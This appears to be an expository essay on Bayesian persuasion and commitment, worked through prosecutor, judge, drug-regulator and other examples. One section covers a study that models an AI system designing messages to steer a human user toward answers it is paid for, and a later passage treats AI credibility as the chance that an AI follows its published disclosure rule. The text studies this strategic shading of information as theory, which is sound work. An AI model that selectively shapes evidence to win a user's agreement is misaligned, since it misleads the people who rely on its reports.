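Real prosecutors presumably dislike convicting innocent people. Suppose a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor, and she loses c whenever the person convicted is innocent. If c is 0.9, convicting an innocent defendant is still worth 0.1 to her, so she designs the investigation to convict as many of them as the judge will tolerate. Her best investigation is the same as before, and the judge still gains nothing. The same is true for any c below 1. If c is 1.1, she doesn't want to convict any innocent people, so she orders the DNA test and the judge is right every time.

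With more kinds of proposal, the receiver's gain rises in steps as the sender gives it more weight. Suppose the four kinds of drug from the last section are worth +6, +2, −2 and −10 to the regulator, and the company values each approval at 1 plus some weight times the regulator's gain. If the weight is below 0.1, the company wants even the harmful drugs approved, and the regulator's total gain is zero. Between 0.1 and 0.5, it wants all but the harmful drugs approved, and his total is 20. Above 0.5, it wants only the excellent and good drugs approved, and he gets the full 100.

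Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist also switches abruptly, between commissioning a fully revealing study and commissioning none. What she reveals does not depend on how extreme the fixed policy she leans towards is, because her loss from it is the same whatever the study shows, so a lobbyist with extreme views may still fund a fully revealing study.

### Closer preferences and less evidence

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender may reveal either more or less to a receiver whose preferences are closer to her own. Such a receiver responds to information more as she would like, which gives her a reason to reveal more, but he also needs less information before he does what she wants, which lets her reveal less. Closer preferences always leave the sender at least as well off.

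In the examples above, the sender's preferences moved towards the receiver's, and her evidence stayed the same or got better. When the receiver's preferences move towards the sender's, the evidence can get worse. Suppose the regulator's threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5 because he now cares more about patients who are waiting for treatment. With p = 0.3, the company's best trial used to pass about 5 percent of useless drugs and now passes 43 percent. If his threshold fell to 0.3, the company wouldn't run a trial at all. By his own standards, the regulator gains nothing from the evidence in any of these cases. But as his threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the share of approved drugs that work falls from nine in ten to three in ten, which is a loss to anybody who still holds the old standard.

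A sender who comes to care more about the receiver may still give him less evidence. Curello and Sinander add some function of the receiver's expected payoff to the sender's own payoff. If the function is a fixed share, or rises faster as he becomes better off, she never switches to a strictly less informative experiment. If it rises more slowly as he becomes better off, she may, because she then cares more about sparing him bad prospects than about improving good ones. Evidence raises his payoff on average, but it also spreads out his prospects, since some results are good news for him and others are bad. If she dislikes that spread enough, she will prefer to tell him less.

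### Many judgments on one message

So far the receiver has made one decision based on each piece of evidence. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a setting where the sender is an AI system and the receiver is a human user who makes many decisions based on a single message.

The state is a string of n bits, each of which can stand for a yes-or-no fact. The AI system observes the whole string and commits in advance to a rule for choosing its message based on the string. The user knows only this rule and how likely each possible string is. After seeing the message, the user guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The system scores a point for each bit the user guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct. Each bit is therefore a proposal that the user accepts by guessing 1, with a threshold of one half. With a single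 bit, this is the same as the prosecutor and judge example.

Yachbes and Tardos compare the user's score under the system's best message rule with R₀, his score from the prior alone. If several rules are equally good for the system, they take the one that is best for the user. They prove that his score is at most (n + R₀)/2, halfway between R₀ and a perfect score of n. Since he can get at least n/2 alone by guessing the more likely value of each bit, the message can multiply his score by at most 3/2. These are upper bounds, although the paper's title uses the word "guarantees". His score is at least R₀ because he can ignore the message.

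The first of the proof's two steps adds the user's score to the system's. When the true bit is 1, a guess of 1 gives both sides a point and a guess of 0 gives neither side a point. When the true bit is 0, exactly one side gets a point whatever the guess. The sum therefore averages at most n plus the expected number of 1s, so each point the system can be sure of lowers the upper bound on the user's average score by one point.

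The second step is to find a message rule that gives the system a decent score under any prior. The system draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the user both strings without saying which is real. The user considers them equally likely, so wherever at least one has a 1, the probability of a 1 is at least one half and he guesses 1 (ties go to the system). For a bit with a prior of 0.3, he guesses 1 with probability 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The most the system could get from that bit is 0.6, and full disclosure would give it 0.3. For every prior probability, this rule scores at least the midpoint between the maximum and the full-disclosure score. The system's best rule must do at least as well, so subtracting the midpoint from the combined total gives the bound.

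Suppose there are ten bits, each with a prior of 0.3. The user scores 7 alone, and the general bound on his score is 8.5. But their combined score is at most 13 and the system can get 5.1 with the trick, so he can get at most 7.9. He can't reach the factor of 3/2, because that would require every bit to be a coin flip, and then the system would reveal nothing, the user would guess 1 for every bit, and he would gain nothing.

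The user gains nothing under any prior that makes the bits independent. The system can apply the prosecutor's method to each bit separately, because the user learns nothing about the other bits from what it reveals about one. The gain stays small when the bits are nearly independent. If every string is at least 95 percent as likely as it would be under independence, the user gains at most 0.05 points per bit.

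Correlation between the bits helps the receiver. Yachbes and Tardos's example has six bits but only six possible strings. Five of the bits have a prior of one half, and the third has a prior of 0.4. Without the sender, the receiver gets 3.1 bits right on average. If the bits were independent, the sender could get the receiver to guess 1 on an average of 5.8 bits, and the receiver would still get only about 3.1 right. To do that, the sender would sometimes have to reveal that the third bit is 0 while leaving the other five at exactly one half. This is impossible with the six strings, because any message revealing that the third bit is 0 also shifts the odds on some of the others.

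So the system can get only 5 guesses of 1, and the user gets 3.9 bits right. The user gains all 0.8 points that the system loses. For instance, one of the system's four messages narrows the string down to two candidates that agree on the first four bits, so the user is certain of those and gets five of the six right. The user's score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. The largest possible factor over all priors is between that and 3/2, and Yachbes and Tardos leave the exact value open.

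The model treats both kinds of error as equally bad for the user, so the bounds don't cover a reviewer who needs to be 90 percent sure before approving anything. It also assumes that the system sees the whole state, that the system has no competitors, and that the user's score is a plain count of correct guesses. Yachbes and Tardos propose relaxing the last three assumptions in future work, but not the assumption of commitment, which the bounds depend on.

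## Two forms of skepticism: a stricter standard and a lower prior

The judge would gain from the prosecutor's evidence if he could make her stop adding innocent defendants sooner. An announced standard r, set above his own threshold of 0.5, does this if she is sure he will keep to it. She then designs her test for r instead of q, and the best conviction rate she can get is p/r. With p = 0.3, the results are:

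| Announced standard r | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.90 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| 1.00 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The first step, from 0.5 to 0.75, produces two-thirds of the possible gain. Even when the judge demands certainty, the prosecutor investigates, because 30 convictions are better for her than none.

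A judge who announces a threshold of 0.75 receives the same investigation whether or not that is his real threshold. He gains 20 correct verdicts from it if he actually cares equally about both errors, but nothing by his own standards if his real threshold is 0.75.

### Keeping the promise

Suppose the judge has announced that he will convict only if his posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.75, and the prosecutor orders a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 20 innocent ones. When the test flags a defendant, the judge's posterior is 0.6. Convicting would be right six times in ten and acquitting only four, so a judge who cares about getting this verdict right wants to convict. The prosecutor knows he would also want to convict at 0.55 or 0.51, so she ignores the announcement and designs the test for a threshold of 0.5.

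By rejecting her evidence, he would lose 10 correct verdicts per 100 defendants. If she believed he would reject it, she would bring evidence worth 0.75 instead, and he would gladly convict on it. "Demand 0.75" and "supply 0.75" are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a threat he would not carry out. The gain in the table therefore requires the receiver to commit to his standard. A law might commit him, as written standards may commit a drug regulator, or a judge might build a reputation over many cases.

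He could also hand the decision to someone who really is stricter. Robertson (2018), in *Wrongful Conviction, Persuasion and Loss Aversion*, studies a loss-averse judge who gains 1 from each correct verdict, gets nothing for acquitting a guilty person, and loses 2.75 for convicting an innocent one. The 2.75 is an average of experimental estimates of loss aversion, not a measurement of judges. These payoffs give a conviction threshold of 15/19, or about 0.79. The prosecutor's best test now flags 11 percent of innocent defendants instead of 43 percent, and the conviction rate falls from 60 percent to 38 percent.

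The loss-averse judge reaches the correct verdict 92 times in 100. He gains nothing by his own measure, but a government that weighs both errors equally gains 22 correct verdicts per 100 by appointing such a judge. This gain doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

Robertson also shows that persuasion fails if the prosecutor underestimates the judge's loss aversion, just as it fails when she doesn't realize that a judge under-reacts to evidence. Robertson suggests that privately informing judges about the harm of wrongful convictions could strengthen their loss aversion and prevent some of those convictions. But if the aim is accuracy, the prosecutor should know about the briefing too. Otherwise she would go on supplying evidence that raises the probability of guilt only to 0.5, and 30 guilty people would go free along with the innocent. If she knew, she would order a better test.

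### When the standard is too high

Tests have been free so far. Suppose one costs the prosecutor 0.35 of the value of a conviction. She will run a test only if the conviction rate p/r is at least 0.35, so r can be at most 0.3/0.35, or about 0.86. At that standard the judge convicts 35 of every 100 defendants, five of them innocent, and decides 95 cases correctly. If he announces a standard of 0.9 instead, she runs no test, and he acquits everyone and decides 70 cases correctly.

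At a standard of 0.86, the prosecutor is indifferent between investigating and not, as the judge was between his two verdicts in the basic model. But the judge has to know her costs to find this point, and if he sets the standard even slightly too high, he loses the whole benefit of an investigation. Suppose her cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.35. If he demands certainty, he is right 100 times out of 100 when her cost is 0.1 and 70 times when it is 0.35, for an average of 85. If he announces 0.86, he is right 95 times at either cost. The prosecutor usually knows her costs better than he does, and has a reason to exaggerate them.

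Costs can also change which test the prosecutor chooses. Robertson cites figures from a 2014 version of the courtroom example by Gentzkow and Kamenica, in which the prosecutor pays for her signals. The conviction rate is 43 percent and the test flags 31 percent of innocent defendants, which implies that it flags only about 70 percent of guilty ones. In this model, some guilty defendants go free because identifying them would cost the prosecutor too much.

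A standard can also be too strict for any available test to meet. Suppose the best test flags every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in ten. A match then justifies a posterior of 30/37, or about 0.81. A judge who accepts that evidence is right 93 times in 100. If he has promised to require 0.9, he acquits all 30 guilty defendants and is right 70 times. The promise now hurts him, because he rejects evidence he would like to act on and gets no better evidence in return. A standard of 1 has the best row in the table, but it would rule out every test that ever flags an innocent person.

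### A receiver who starts out more pessimistic

A receiver can also be skeptical by thinking from the start that the proposal is probably bad. Suppose the prosecutor believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and the judge believes that 10 percent are. Each knows the other's belief but doesn't treat it as evidence, and they agree about how any test works.

The judge starts with odds of nine to one against guilt. To reach a posterior of 0.5, he needs a match that is nine times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The prosecutor's best test therefore flags every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in nine. She expects it to flag 0.3 + 0.7/9 of all defendants, or about 38 percent, while the judge expects it to flag 20 percent.

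Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, work out the general relation between the two sides' beliefs. Let pS be the sender's prior, pR the receiver's, and m the sender's posterior after some result. The receiver's posterior is then

m·(pR/pS) / (m·(pR/pS) + (1 − m)·(1 − pR)/(1 − pS)).

The formula doesn't depend on the test, so once the two priors are known, each of her posteriors corresponds to exactly one of his. His threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a posterior of about 0.79 for her, so she behaves as she would towards a judge who shared her prior and required 0.79. This is close to the loss-averse judge's threshold only by coincidence. Alonso and Câmara conclude that disagreement doesn't give the sender more ways to persuade, because she can produce the same distributions of her own posterior as she could with a shared prior.

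A pessimistic judge doesn't have to force himself to reject weak evidence, as he might under an announced standard, because rejecting it seems best to him. But his pessimism improves his verdicts only if his prior is wrong. If 30 percent of defendants are guilty, he convicts 38 of every 100 and is right 92 times, 22 more than he would be with the correct prior. If only 10 percent are guilty, as he believes, he convicts 10 guilty and 10 innocent people and is right 90 times, the same as if he had acquitted everyone.

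Underestimating the prior helps the judge only while the prosecutor can respond to it. Suppose 30 percent of defendants are guilty and the only test available is for the culprit's blood type, which 20 percent of people share. A judge with the correct prior would convict after a match and be right in 86 of 100 cases. A judge who believes the prior is 0.1 has a posterior of only 0.36 after a match, so he acquits everyone and is right in 70. A judge also can't get the benefit by pretending to have a low prior. If his real prior is 0.3 and he claims that it is 0.1, he will still want to convict at a true posterior of 0.6, and the prosecutor will treat the claim as she treated the announcement of 0.75.

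Misplaced optimism is worse. A judge who thinks that 40 percent of defendants are guilty when only 30 percent are will convict on a test that flags two-thirds of innocent defendants. Out of every 100 defendants, he convicts about 77 and reaches the right verdict in only about 53 cases. With no evidence, he would acquit everyone and be right 70 times. The earlier result that persuasion can't hurt the receiver assumes that his prior is correct.

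Alonso and Câmara call a receiver a *skeptic* if the sender would be better off with a receiver who shared her beliefs, and a *believer* otherwise. In their main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy. His effort equals the benefit he expects from it, which may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7 and is a believer. The politician expects a fully revealing pilot study to cut his effort to 1.1 on average.

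Her best study reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he concludes that the benefit is probably 2, and his effort rises to 1.83. He gives this second result a probability of 0.6. She gives it 0.9, with most of that probability coming from the case where the benefit is 1. She therefore expects the study to raise his effort to 1.8 on average, even though she already considers him too optimistic.

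Alonso and Câmara prove that a sender can find an experiment that benefits her for almost any pair of priors when there are at least three states, the receiver adjusts his action smoothly with his expectation, and some mild conditions hold. The theorem doesn't cover a judge choosing between two verdicts on a defendant who is either guilty or innocent. With two states, a sender who is less optimistic than the receiver always thinks the favorable results are less likely than the receiver does.

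The underlying method does carry over to yes-or-no decisions with several kinds of proposal. Alonso and Câmara show that a sender with her own prior chooses as if she shared the receiver's prior but weighted her payoff in each state by the ratio of her probability to his. Suppose the four kinds of drug from before, worth +6, +2, −2 and −10 to the regulator, number 10, 20, 40 and 30 in every 100, as the company believes. The regulator thinks they number 10, 20, 67 and 3. The company's weight is then 30/3, or 10, on a harmful drug and 40/67, or about 0.6, on a weak one. Per unit of loss to the regulator, approving a harmful drug is now worth 1 to the company and approving a weak one about 0.3.

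So the order reverses, and the company's best trial passes every harmful drug before any weak ones. When a regulator is wrong about one particular danger, the company can design its trial to let that danger through. Here the regulator approves about 81 drugs in 100, including all 30 harmful ones, and loses about 242, almost as much as if he had approved everything.

### When the sender doesn't know the receiver's threshold

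A prosecutor who doesn't know how strict the judge is can choose one test based on how likely each type of judge is, as in the example with the lenient and strict judges. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) prove in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that, when the receiver has two actions and payoffs are linear in the state, a sender can't improve on the best single test by asking the receiver for his threshold and designing an experiment for his answer.

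A receiver who can choose from several experiments chooses the one that gives him the highest expected payoff at his threshold. Plotted against the threshold, that payoff is a convex curve between the payoff from no information and the payoff from full information. Kolotilin and his co-authors show that a single experiment can produce any such curve, and that the curve also determines the sender's payoff. Offering several experiments is therefore equivalent to offering one, but this equivalence fails when there are more than two actions or payoffs are not linear.

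Their 2016 working paper also describes the best experiment in detail. If the distribution of thresholds is log-concave, as many familiar bell-shaped distributions are, and the sender puts the same weight on every receiver's welfare, she should reveal the exact state if it is below some cutoff and otherwise reveal only that it is above the cutoff. They call this *upper censorship*.

In the consumer example, the match between product and buyer was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Now suppose that the consumer's alternative can also be worth anything from 0 to 1, with a density that rises linearly to 0.7 and then falls linearly. A firm that could see each consumer's alternative would tailor its trials, sell to about 75 percent of consumers, and leave them with no gain from the evidence. If the firm can't see the alternatives, its best trial reveals the exact match when it is below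 about 0.48 and otherwise reveals only that it is above that level. The firm then sells to 46 percent, and consumers on average get more than four-fifths of what perfect information would be worth to them. They get this gain by keeping their alternatives private, without promising anything or demanding more than they need.

The earlier finding that stricter receivers get more information also holds here, and the working paper applies it to a government that censors the press. Each outlet endorses the government when the state of affairs is above the outlet's standard, and the government does best to permit loyal outlets and close the others. Loyal outlets still inform people because they criticize the government only when things are really bad. The government closes more outlets if public opinion shifts in its favor.

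A receiver may also have private information. Vurankaya and Topcu ask whether a sender can learn what a receiver's hidden source tells him if she sees only whether he accepts. Suppose the judge has an informant who is right 80 percent of the time. If the prosecutor's evidence alone gives a posterior below 0.2, the judge acquits whatever the informant tells him. Between 0.2 and 0.8 he follows the informant, and at 0.8 or above he always convicts.

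The prosecutor can find this out by trying tests of different strengths and learning afterwards who was guilty. As her evidence gets stronger, the conviction rate among guilty defendants jumps from 0 to 80 percent and then to 100. Among innocent defendants it jumps from 0 to 20 percent and then to 100. The jumps happen at the judge's two thresholds, and the prosecutor can infer from their sizes how often the informant is right. Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm searches for such jumps, estimates the hidden source from them, and then uses one experiment for the remaining rounds.

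Over T rounds, the sender's total shortfall compared with knowing the source from the start grows no faster than about T to the power 3/4. Her average shortfall per round therefore shrinks, but halving the bound on it takes 16 times as many rounds. The result assumes that the source never changes, and that the sender knows the prior, the receiver's payoffs and how many signals the source can give. Calculating the final experiment can also take exponentially long. Even so, a hidden source protects a receiver less if he decides many similar cases in the same way. The sender would find it harder to learn a judge's source if he changed informants now and then.

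### When the evidence already exists

An announced standard works by changing which test the prosecutor orders, so it has no such effect if she already has her evidence and can only choose what to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) analyze this case for a yes-or-no decision in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*. The speaker knows the state and can show only some of the evidence. The listener sets a rule for which evidence will convince him, aiming to make as few mistakes as possible.

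In one of their examples, the speaker has taken two tests, and each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The listener wants to accept if the scores add up to at least 1, but the speaker can show him only one of them. If he accepts any score above 1/2, he makes a mistake a quarter of the time. His best rule is to require a score of at least 2/3, which reduces his mistakes to a sixth of the time.

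This looks like an announced standard, since 2/3 is higher than the average he needs, but he can apply it without any promise. He knows that she shows her better score. If she shows 0.6, the other score is between 0 and 0.6, and the chance that it is high enough, at 0.4 or more, is only one in three, so he wants to reject. If she shows 2/3, the chance is one half, and he is indifferent. A stricter standard wouldn't help him. If he required 0.8, he would make mistakes 22 percent of the time, because she can't raise her scores to meet the standard and he would turn down many good candidates.

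Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model is *ex-post optimal*, meaning that after hearing the speaker, the listener would want to do what the rule prescribes. They also show that he never needs to decide by lottery. Suppose he does, and consider the evidence he accepts with the lowest probability strictly between zero and one. If the speakers who rely on it mostly deserve acceptance, he does at least as well by raising that probability. If they mostly don't, he does at least as well by rejecting them outright.

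*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for decisions on a scale, such as setting a salary. In an example from the 2015 working paper, a dean wants to pay a professor what she is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Those with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean pays everyone who shows nothing 50, the average value of that group.

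Suppose the dean could commit to a salary scale in advance. To get professors with bad news to reveal it, he would have to pay them at least as much as professors who show nothing, although they are worth less. That can only move salaries further from the right values, so his best scale is the one he would have used without committing.

The general theorem requires that the evidence be verifiable, that anyone be able to reveal all of their evidence, and that everyone want the highest reward, whatever they know. Revealing everything must also have a slight built-in advantage over revealing part, which rules out some implausible equilibria. The dean's payoff must have a single peak for any belief he might hold, so the theorem doesn't cover Glazer and Rubinstein's yes-or-no decisions. Hart and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the theorem can fail if any one of these conditions is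 dropped.

They apply the result to the right to remain silent. A court that promises not to hold a defendant's silence against him has committed itself to a rule, and in their model no such promise can make its decisions more accurate than the inferences it would otherwise draw from silence. The dean would be doing the same if he paid 60 to everyone who shows nothing, as if nobody were hiding bad news, and his average squared error would rise from 150 to 225. The model measures only accuracy, however, and the usual case for the right to silence also rests on protecting people from pressure to incriminate themselves.

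Commitment matters again if the professors want different things. In another example, half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad news and are worth 30. Those with bad news want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Without commitment, everyone stays silent and gets 45. If the dean commits to paying 75 for silence and 30 for bad news, professors with bad news reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. He then pays them what they are worth and overpays only the others. But once he knows that a silent professor is worth 60, he would rather pay her 60, and if professors expected that, those with bad news would hide it again.

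## What the sender gains by binding herself

A promise from the receiver usually gains him nothing once the evidence exists. A promise from the sender, made before she knows what the evidence will show, can be worth a great deal to her. Suppose again that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts at a posterior of 0.5 or more. The prosecutor will learn the truth about each defendant, and her results depend on what the rules let her do with it:

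| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say anything (cheap talk) | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Hide evidence but not fake it | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Bind herself in advance to a test and its result | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Compared with evidence that she can hide but not fake, commitment doubles her convictions and costs the judge 30 correct verdicts.

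### Why talk alone fails

The judge learns nothing from a prosecutor who would call every defendant guilty, and a more complicated set of messages doesn't help the prosecutor. If one message gave a better chance of conviction than another, she would always send the better one, so every message she uses must give the same chance. The posteriors after those messages average to the prior of 0.3, so at least one is 0.3 or lower. The judge acquits at that posterior, so the chance of conviction is zero after every message.

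Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, compare commitment with cheap talk using the graph of the sender's payoff. A committed sender can join any two points on the graph with a straight line, but a sender who relies on cheap talk can use only flat lines. In the judge example, no flat line joining two points on the graph is above zero at a prior of 0.3.

### Why hiding evidence fails too

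When the prosecutor can hide evidence but not fake it, the judge's suspicion of her silence can make hiding it useless. Grossman and Milgrom's argument for this, now called *unraveling*, is easiest to see with several grades of quality. Suppose restaurants know their hygiene scores, which are 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 in equal numbers, and customers pay more the higher the score they expect. If no restaurant posts its score, customers expect 70 everywhere, so the restaurants with 80 and 90 post theirs. The rest now average 60, so those with 70 post too. That leaves an average of 55, so those with 60 post. Customers then know that any restaurant that hasn't posted its score has a 50.

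With a judge who can only convict or acquit, unraveling takes a single step. Even if the prosecutor hid all the evidence, the judge's posterior would stay at 0.3 and he would acquit. She therefore shows the incriminating evidence against all 30 guilty defendants. The defendants she is silent about are all innocent, so the judge decides every case correctly. A company that knew which of its drugs were excellent, good, weak or harmful, and could prove it, would likewise win approval for the 30 excellent and good ones, compared with 72 under commitment.

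The argument is weaker when the receiver would accept by default. If 60 defendants in 100 were guilty and the prosecutor never showed any evidence, the judge would convict all 100, so the prosecutor would gain nothing by showing it. But if she showed incriminating evidence anyway, because doing so would not hurt her case, the judge would infer innocence whenever she showed nothing and would convict only 60. The argument also requires the judge to know that the prosecutor has evidence to show.

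In practice, unraveling is often incomplete. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, cite field studies in which it failed for restaurant hygiene cards and food nutrition labels. They also cite laboratory work by Jin and co-authors, who found that receivers were not skeptical enough of senders who showed nothing.

A prosecutor who can bind herself would use the same evidence in the opposite way, promising to show the evidence that clears 40 of the 70 innocent defendants and nothing about the other 60 people, of whom 30 are guilty. When she shows nothing, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.5, so he convicts. She wins 60 convictions without producing incriminating evidence. The promise is hard to keep because, once she holds evidence that would clear someone, she would rather stay silent.

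### A report that the sender can sometimes rewrite

Most real senders are only partly bound by their commitments. Suppose the prosecutor publicly orders a test. With probability c, the judge receives its true result. Otherwise, the prosecutor learns whether the defendant is guilty and writes whatever report she likes. The judge knows c but can't tell whether the report he receives is the true result. In this model, from Lipnowski and colleagues, c is the sender's *credibility*. It could represent the independence of a crime laboratory, or the chance that an AI system follows its published rule for selecting evidence.

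If the judge convicts on a match, the prosecutor reports a match whenever she is free to. Suppose the official test flags every guilty defendant and a share b of innocent ones. All 30 guilty defendants then match, whether or not she rewrites the report. The number of innocent defendants who match is

70 × (1 − c + c·b).

The judge convicts if this is at most 30. The largest false-positive rate she can put into the official test is therefore

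b = 1 − 4/(7c).

The official test's false-match rate b is 3/7 when c = 1. When c = 0.8, b is 2/7, and rewritten reports account for the remaining false matches. In both cases 30 innocent defendants match and the judge convicts 60 people. At c = 4/7, b reaches zero, so the official test is perfect and tampering produces all 30 false matches. If c is any lower, more than 30 innocent defendants match even with a perfect official test, so the judge acquits everyone and the conviction rate drops abruptly from 60 percent to zero.

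Lipnowski and colleagues' general theorem gives the same figure. It requires that, for each state, the sender gets her best outcome at least as often as that state occurs while she is free to rewrite. For innocent defendants, 30 must be at least 70 × (1 − c), so c must be at least 4/7. The prosecutor's payoff has no intermediate values because each of her results either reveals the state or leads to a conviction. Lipnowski and colleagues show that such a sender gets either her full-commitment payoff or no more than she would get by revealing nothing.

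The critical value of c is one minus the false-positive rate of the best test under full commitment, so stricter receivers require more credible senders. For a regulator with q = 0.9, the best test passes about 5 percent of useless drugs, so the company needs a credibility of about 95 percent. If the regulator demanded certainty, any chance of tampering would end all approvals. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the sender's payoff commonly collapses at some lower level of credibility, but that small doubts about her credibility don't reduce it below the full-commitment payoff except in special cases, such as a regulator who demands certainty.

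A judge who announces a standard also has to allow for tampering. If c is 0.8, even a perfect official test leaves 14 innocent defendants among 44 matches, so the judge's posterior can't exceed about 0.68. He is right in 86 cases out of 100 if he announces that figure as his standard, but in only 70 if he announces 0.75, because he then convicts nobody.

The prosecutor's 60 percent also holds only in her best equilibrium. When c is between 4/7 and 0.7, there is another equilibrium in which the judge acquits whatever the report. Because the report then doesn't affect the verdict, the prosecutor may rewrite it to clear the guilty and incriminate the innocent, so the judge is right to ignore it. If c is above 0.7, she can rule out this equilibrium by ordering a more accurate test. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin acknowledge that a sender with weak commitment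 may not be able to get the receiver to play the equilibrium she prefers.

Fréchette and colleagues solve the model both for this case and for a prosecutor who can hide evidence but not fake it. If she shows incriminating evidence whenever doing so costs her nothing, she gains from partial commitment only when c is at least 0.7:

| Credibility c | Convictions if she can fake | Correct verdicts | Convictions if she can only hide | Correct verdicts |
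|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 70 | 51 | 79 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 70 | 54 | 76 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

At c = 0.6, the prosecutor does better if she can fake evidence than if she can only hide it. Hiding evidence wins her extra convictions if she stays silent about guilty and innocent defendants alike. But whenever she is free to choose, she shows the evidence against the guilty ones, so fewer guilty defendants remain in the group she stays silent about to offset the innocent ones.

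The judge never gains from the sender's credibility. If she can fake evidence, he is right 70% of the time whatever c is, and if she can only hide it, he does better when her credibility is low.

A receiver with more than two options can gain from doubting the sender's reports, even when the sender can fake them. In Lipnowski and colleagues' example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if its posterior for a good economy is at least 3/4, 0 if it is below 1/4, and 1 otherwise. With full credibility, the leader commissions a central bank report that produces posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4. The firm then invests 1.5 on average, and its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

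If the leader can rewrite the report a third of the time, the firm no longer trusts good news from such a vague report, so she does best to commission one that reveals the truth. Good news still gives the firm a posterior of exactly 3/4, bad news is now conclusive, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If her credibility falls further, she can get no more than the small investment. The judge doesn't benefit in this way because the prosecutor's bad news is already conclusive, so the prosecutor has nothing more to reveal.

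In another case, the sender must report each test truthfully but can run several in private and show only some of them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that the prosecutor can still get her full-commitment payoff in at least one equilibrium.

### When the receiver can check only the totals

Outsiders often can't see how a sender produces her results, but they can count them. Many universities publish their grade distributions, and the distribution of a credit rating agency's scores is also public. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study a receiver who can check only how often each message appears. They call a test credible if, given how the receiver responds, the sender can't gain by changing who gets which message while keeping the total for each message the same.

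Suppose the prosecutor has promised to flag 60 of every 100 defendants, including all 30 guilty ones. She can't gain by flagging a different 60, because every conviction is worth the same to her. Lin and Liu prove that every test is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. The prosecutor therefore still gets 60 percent of defendants convicted, even though nobody can inspect her laboratory.

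This protects the judge only weakly, because the prosecutor is indifferent about which defendants she flags. She could flag 60 innocent defendants and clear all the guilty ones without changing the totals, and the judge would be wrong in 90 cases out of 100. A small concern for the truth removes this danger. If she dislikes convicting an innocent person even a tenth as much as she values a conviction, she strictly prefers to flag the guilty. That concern made no difference to her best test under full commitment, but here it gives her a reason to carry out the test she promised.

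A small stake in the opposite direction makes persuasion impossible. In Lin and Liu's example, a used-car seller has 30 good cars in every 100, and buyers need a posterior of at least 0.5 that a car is good. She gets 2 for any car she sells. An unsold good car is worth 1 to her and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. If she could commit, she would pass all 30 good cars and 30 bad ones and earn 120. Without commitment, she could instead pass 60 bad cars and keep the good ones, which would earn her 150 and still show 60 passes and 40 failures. Buyers foresee this, so a pass doesn't persuade them to buy.

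No other test works for her either. If buyers buy after some message, the cars that get it must include a higher proportion of good ones than the cars buyers reject. The seller can then always gain by swapping good cars from the first group for bad cars from the second. So she sells nothing and is left with 30 good cars worth 1 each.

A school that earns 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one would lose by recommending a weak student in place of a strong one, so its promise is credible. For accept-or-reject decisions, Lin and Liu prove that the sender loses nothing when only the totals are checked, provided acceptance is worth at least as much to her for good proposals as for bad ones. A drug company that pays for the harm its useless drugs cause is like the school. One that could profitably sell its working drugs elsewhere, without this regulator's approval, is closer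 to the car seller.

The method also needs many similar cases. A regulator deciding on a single drug has no totals to check.

### Reputation

A sender who deals with many receivers over time has another reason to keep her word. Suppose the prosecutor appears before a new judge in each case, and every judge can see all her past reports and whether each defendant was guilty. To convict 60 percent of defendants, she must report a match for three in seven innocent defendants and admit a mismatch for the rest. Since each false match wins her a conviction today, she will admit a mismatch only if a false match loses her as much in later cases as that conviction is worth. Her false matches then gain her nothing overall, and her long-run conviction rate is no better than the 30 percent she would get by always telling the truth.

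In Best and Quigley's *Honestly Dishonest* (2016), this kind of reputation achieves optimal persuasion if and only if honest reporting is already optimal, which it isn't for the prosecutor.

A quota does not solve the problem if the full record is public. Judges could tolerate 30 false matches per 100 cases and punish only a prosecutor who exceeded that number, but each judge can see how much of the quota the prosecutor has left. When she has plenty left, she will report a match every time, so the judge should acquit.

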